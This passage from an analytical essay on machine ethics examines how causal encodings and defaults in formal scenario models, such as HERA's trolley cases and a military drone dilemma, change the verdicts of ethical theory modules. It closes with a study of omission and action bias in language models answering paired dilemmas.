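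The same problem arises if a program controls the switch and has to send either "left" or "right" at every moment. What happens without a signal depends on the fallback an engineer installed. Encoding 1 is correct if the fallback is the main track, and encoding 4 is correct if it is the side track. If losing the signal triggers an emergency brake, nobody dies and encoding 2 is correct after all. (If the program could choose to send no signal, the modeller should add that option, since it would save everybody.) Rewiring the fallback would therefore reverse do-no-harm's verdicts on the two signals, even though the fallback never operates and the signals' effects stay the same.

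### Changing one thing at a time

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who has to interpret a conflict between modules:

1. Hold the theory fixed and vary the encoding. List the encodings that give the same outcome for every option, remove those that get the physical facts wrong, and record the verdict in each of the others.
2. Hold the encoding fixed and vary the theory. Repeat this for each remaining encoding.
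3. Trace each conflicting verdict to the clause that decided it, and then to the fact in the scenario model that the clause used.
4. Ask whether defenders of the two theories could agree about that fact and still disagree about the verdict. If they could, the conflict is theoretical.

The utilitarian and Asimovian principles give conflicting verdicts on throwing the switch in all four encodings. The utilitarian verdict comes from comparing totals, and the Asimovian verdict comes from a harm that another option would have avoided. Neither of the clauses that produce these verdicts mentions causes, and defenders of the two principles could agree about every fact in the model, so their disagreement is theoretical.

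The utilitarian principle and do-no-harm disagree about refraining in encodings 1 and 3 but agree in encodings 2 and 4. The result depends on whether refraining causes the five deaths. If the modeller and both sides accept that it doesn't, the remaining conflict is also theoretical. If they haven't discussed it, the conflict the program reports rests on somebody's unexamined choice of equation.

Agreement needs the same check, since encoding 4 hides the conflict between these two principles.

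Sometimes a principle's verdict depends on a clause in an earlier test. Lindner and Bentzen's meritorious principle, which selects the act whose goals benefit the most people, doesn't use causes, but it can select only from acts that the means test permits. Under Reading 2 of that test, it selects refraining in encoding 1 and throwing the switch in encodings 3 and 4. In encoding 2, the test permits neither act. Lindner and Bentzen let the modeller decide which reading suits an application. The two readings give different verdicts on throwing the switch in encoding 1, so the modeller is choosing part of the theory as well as the encoding.

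A verdict that is the same under every equation may still depend on another part of the model, as the double-effect verdict depended on where the modeller put zero. The modeller therefore also needs to vary the list of options and the way the model divides up harms. Step 4 also assumes that people can settle the causal fact without appealing to their moral theories. Somebody who thinks refraining kills the five only because the bystander had a duty to save them can't do that.

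HERA has a feature that could automate part of the first step. Lindner and colleagues let a robot hold several scenario models at once, each with a probability. Its *belief in permissibility* is the total probability of the models in which a principle permits the act. In their example, a robot doesn't know whether people value cakes or deaths, so it starts with four models at 0.25 each and updates them when somebody praises a cake. Under double effect, its belief that it may bake a cake rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Under utilitarianism, it stays at 0.5, because a good act may not be the best one available.

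Lindner and colleagues use this method for uncertain values and plan to extend it to uncertain causes. Suppose we give encoding 1 a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. Do-no-harm then permits refraining with a belief of 0.8 and throwing with a belief of 0.2, while the utilitarian principle permits refraining with a belief of 0 and throwing with a belief of 1. A user who sees a figure strictly between 0 and 1 can tell that the verdict depends on the encoding.

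These figures are not ordinary uncertainty, though. Watching bystanders can't change them, because the encodings agree about everything a bystander can do. They could change if we watched an unattended switch, but only after somebody had decided that "neither" means "nobody is there".

### Asking the program for its reasons

Lindner and Möllney wrote a procedure for the third step, tracing a verdict to its clause, that extracts reasons from HERA's principles. A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict, and a *necessary reason* is a smallest condition that the verdict requires.

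Their example has one person on each track. Do-no-harm permits refraining, and the program gives two sufficient reasons:

- refraining causes neither the death of the person on the main track nor the survival of the person on the side track;
- refraining doesn't cause that death, and that survival isn't bad.

It also gives two necessary reasons. One is that "the death of person 1 is not caused", where person 1 is the person on the main track. The other is that the survival of the person on the side track isn't both bad and caused.

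The program then searches for a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one, an idea adapted from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. The only such reason is that refraining does not cause the death. A user following the procedure above can therefore go to the equation for that death, and rewriting it with a2 reverses the verdict. For the deontological principle, the corresponding reason is that refraining is not morally bad, so a user should check the value of the act instead.

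The explanation should also mention HERA's rule that keeps a2 out of every equation, because that rule is why the death counts as uncaused.

The method also has trouble when several facts are each enough for the verdict. If pulling the lever kills two people, either death is sufficient to forbid it. The necessary reasons then take the form "this death or that one", and no necessary reason is part of a sufficient one. The same problem would arise if a modeller gave each of the five people on the main track a separate variable and let refraining cause their deaths. With one variable for all five deaths, the program would give a simple reason.

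Explaining a double-effect verdict took several minutes on a desktop computer, even with one person on each track. The published language can label a consequence good, bad or neutral but can't compare utilities freely, so it would need an extension to explain a utilitarian verdict.

### A drone with two missions

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, examined their own formalism for subjective choices. They replace actions with *decisions*, which include doing nothing, because a formalism built on actions has difficulty with an agent that doesn't intervene or lets somebody else act. Each decision leads to an event, which leads to a new state of the world.

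In one model of the footbridge case, pushing a man off the bridge leads to the event "trolley hits fatman", and doing nothing leads to "trolley hits five people", so inaction has effects just as an act does. The model's double-effect module forbids pushing because it is bad in itself and uses a death as a means. It also forbids doing nothing, because the five deaths are out of proportion to the one man's survival. In HERA's trolley case, by contrast, Lindner and colleagues describe refraining as either permissible or outside the principle's scope. Much of this difference comes from what the two models count as an effect of doing nothing, rather than from a disagreement about double effect.

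Their main example is a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone gets there, the launcher fires at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory in danger. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which saves the factory, but the missile harms the civilians.

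| Theory | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Utilitarian, with no ranking | undetermined | undetermined |
| Deontological | acceptable | acceptable |
| Double effect | unacceptable | depends on how it compares harms and benefits |

Double effect rejects blocking the missile because the destruction of the drone is bad and counts as the means of keeping the civilians safe. Bonnemains and colleagues present this as a limit of the doctrine, and ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. Changing the encoding while keeping the doctrine fixed suggests that the problem lies in the model instead. A drone that survived the impact would have protected the civilians just as well. If the modeller adds a neutral fact, "the drone stops the missile", and makes the civilians'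 safety depend on that, the loss of the drone becomes a side effect. Double effect then accepts blocking the missile and no longer conflicts with the utilitarian verdict.

The verdict on destroying the launcher depends instead on which proportionality rule is used. Under one rule, every harm must be in proportion to some benefit, and the harm to the civilians passes because the researchers assume that it is in proportion to saving the factory. Under the other rule, every benefit must have some harm in proportion to it, and the decision fails because harming people is out of proportion to keeping a drone undamaged. The choice of rule is part of the theory module, but the encoding also matters, because the decision would pass under both rules if the modeller listed the factory's safety as the only benefit. Listing an extra benefit can therefore make a decision unacceptable, which is strange.

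Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that formalising a dilemma doesn't remove subjectivity but lets people locate it more precisely. They find it in several places:

- the selection of facts, and the sensors that supply them;
- the labels "positive" and "negative", and the ranking of people above goods whatever the amounts;
- the classification of decisions as good, neutral or bad, including whether it is bad to do nothing when you see somebody lie;
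- the judgments of proportion, and the rule that extends them to sets of facts;
- their own interpretation of each theory.

This list is useful, but it gives little guidance on which harms belong to a decision. The paper considers causal links between facts only for double effect. In the drone model, harm to the civilians is a consequence of the event "destroy launcher", although the missile does the harm. The drone also has no option of doing nothing, despite the paper's general assumption that an agent always has one. With that option in the model, a module could determine that the missile would have hit the shed if the drone had done nothing.

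Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier noticed part of this problem in an earlier paper, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*. They wrote that their function from events to effects does not distinguish preventing something that would have happened naturally from causing something to happen. They added a symbol for one fact leading to another, and in the drone case they use it to say that the drone's destruction leads to the civilians being safe. But the civilians are safe from the start, so keeping something true still counts as bringing it about.

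### One model, several models or a fuller one

One remedy is to make every module use a single neutral model. This makes verdicts easy to compare, and it works for theories whose verdicts depend only on outcomes. But no encoding in the table is neutral about causes. Encoding 1 is the best description of an ordinary switch, yet with HERA's principles it makes every module treat refraining as killing nobody. A modeller could remove all causal information, but then the do-no-harm and double effect principles couldn't run.

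Another remedy is to give each theory its own model, containing the information that theory needs. Researchers who work on a single theory already do this, as Lindner and Bentzen did for one Kantian test and Olson did for another. But researchers can then no longer hold the encoding fixed across theories. If a Kantian model contains a promise that the utilitarian model leaves out, the modules may disagree simply because one of them has less information. Olson plans to explore causal agency models in future work, which might bring the two Kantian tests closer together. Until then, separate models are safest when a program derives them from a common description by published rules, so that a user can see what each translation added or dropped.

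The best remedy seems to be a shared model that stores dependence, production and the default as separate facts. For the ordinary switch, the model would contain the following.

| Fact | If he throws the switch | If he refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence: whose deaths he could have avoided by choosing the other option | the one | the five |
| Production: whose deaths his conduct produces | the one | nobody |
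| Default: who dies if nobody touches the switch | the five | the five |

Each module would have to declare which row it uses. A do-no-harm module that used production would forbid throwing and permit refraining. One that used dependence would forbid both and, when there are only two options, would be the same as the Asimovian principle. The choice that was implicit in a negation sign in the four encodings would then be an explicit choice between two named principles, and a dispute about killing and letting die should be about that choice.

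This remedy gives the modeller more work. Production is hard to identify, as in the case of the gun that works by releasing a catch, and people would still disagree about the spring-loaded lever. But they would at least be disagreeing about an entry labelled "default". That entry should record only what would physically happen without the agent. If a module depends on what the agent owed somebody, that obligation should be derived from the module's own theory.

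### Language models and reversed defaults

Researchers have also changed the default to test language models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents each dilemma in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the action version, a friend who can kill it humanely is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the omission version, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

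If a model answers "no" both times, the deer goes on suffering in one version and dies quickly in the other. The study counts two noes as *omission bias* and two yeses as *action bias*. A model that answers "yes" once and "no" once chooses the same outcome in both versions.

Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection, which gave 657 usable pairs. They then had a language model answer each pair in five roles: a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept the 218 pairs in which at least one role consistently preferred one outcome and another consistently preferred the opposite.

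Eight models answered these pairs without any role. On average, they answered "no" to both versions in 30% of pairs, with rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini also had the highest rate of action bias, at 22.7%, so its low figure doesn't mean it was unbiased. Within each of three model families, the larger model had less omission bias. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49.1% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. Rates for five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, ranged from 6% to 25.2%.

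These rates are for unusually difficult dilemmas. The eight main models averaged about 17% on random samples of all 657 pairs. Most of the models were also small or old by the time of the study, so the figures may not hold for the newest systems.

The researchers then tried four prompts. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred |
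|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Argue against your first answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

Thinking step by step halved omission bias but more than doubled action bias. Stating a principle helped on average, but it made Llama 3.1 8B much worse, raising its omission bias from 49.1% to 89.6%. Asking the models to imagine the default reversed, which resembles the first step of the procedure above, had the worst results. To vary a default, it is better to write out both versions than to ask a language model to imagine the other one.

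Lee and colleagues suggest that the successful prompts work because the model considers moral principles before answering. Their check gives this only modest support. They examined 517 cases in which a model had answered "no" twice and then answered again step by step. It named an ethical theory or principle in 38.1% of the cases where its answers became consistent, and in 43.8% of those where it switched to answering "yes" twice.

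The study can't show whether formal reasoners have the same problem. Language models don't keep the scenario and the theory in separate parts, so nobody can hold one fixed while varying the other. The default also changes between the two versions of a dilemma, because the friend is waiting in one and about to act in the other, whereas the four trolley encodings differ only in their equations. And a model that answers "no" both times may be showing reluctance to overrule a friend rather than a preference for inaction.

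The paired design would still be a good test for a theory module. Suppose the case is reversed, so that the trolley will turn onto the side track unless the bystander keeps it on the main track. Under HERA's utilitarian principle, he should throw the switch in the original case and leave the trolley alone in the reversed one, so one person dies each time. Under do-no-harm, he should do nothing in either case, because intervening would kill somebody in both. Lee and colleagues would count the do-no-harm answers as omission bias, although the module applied the same rule correctly both times.
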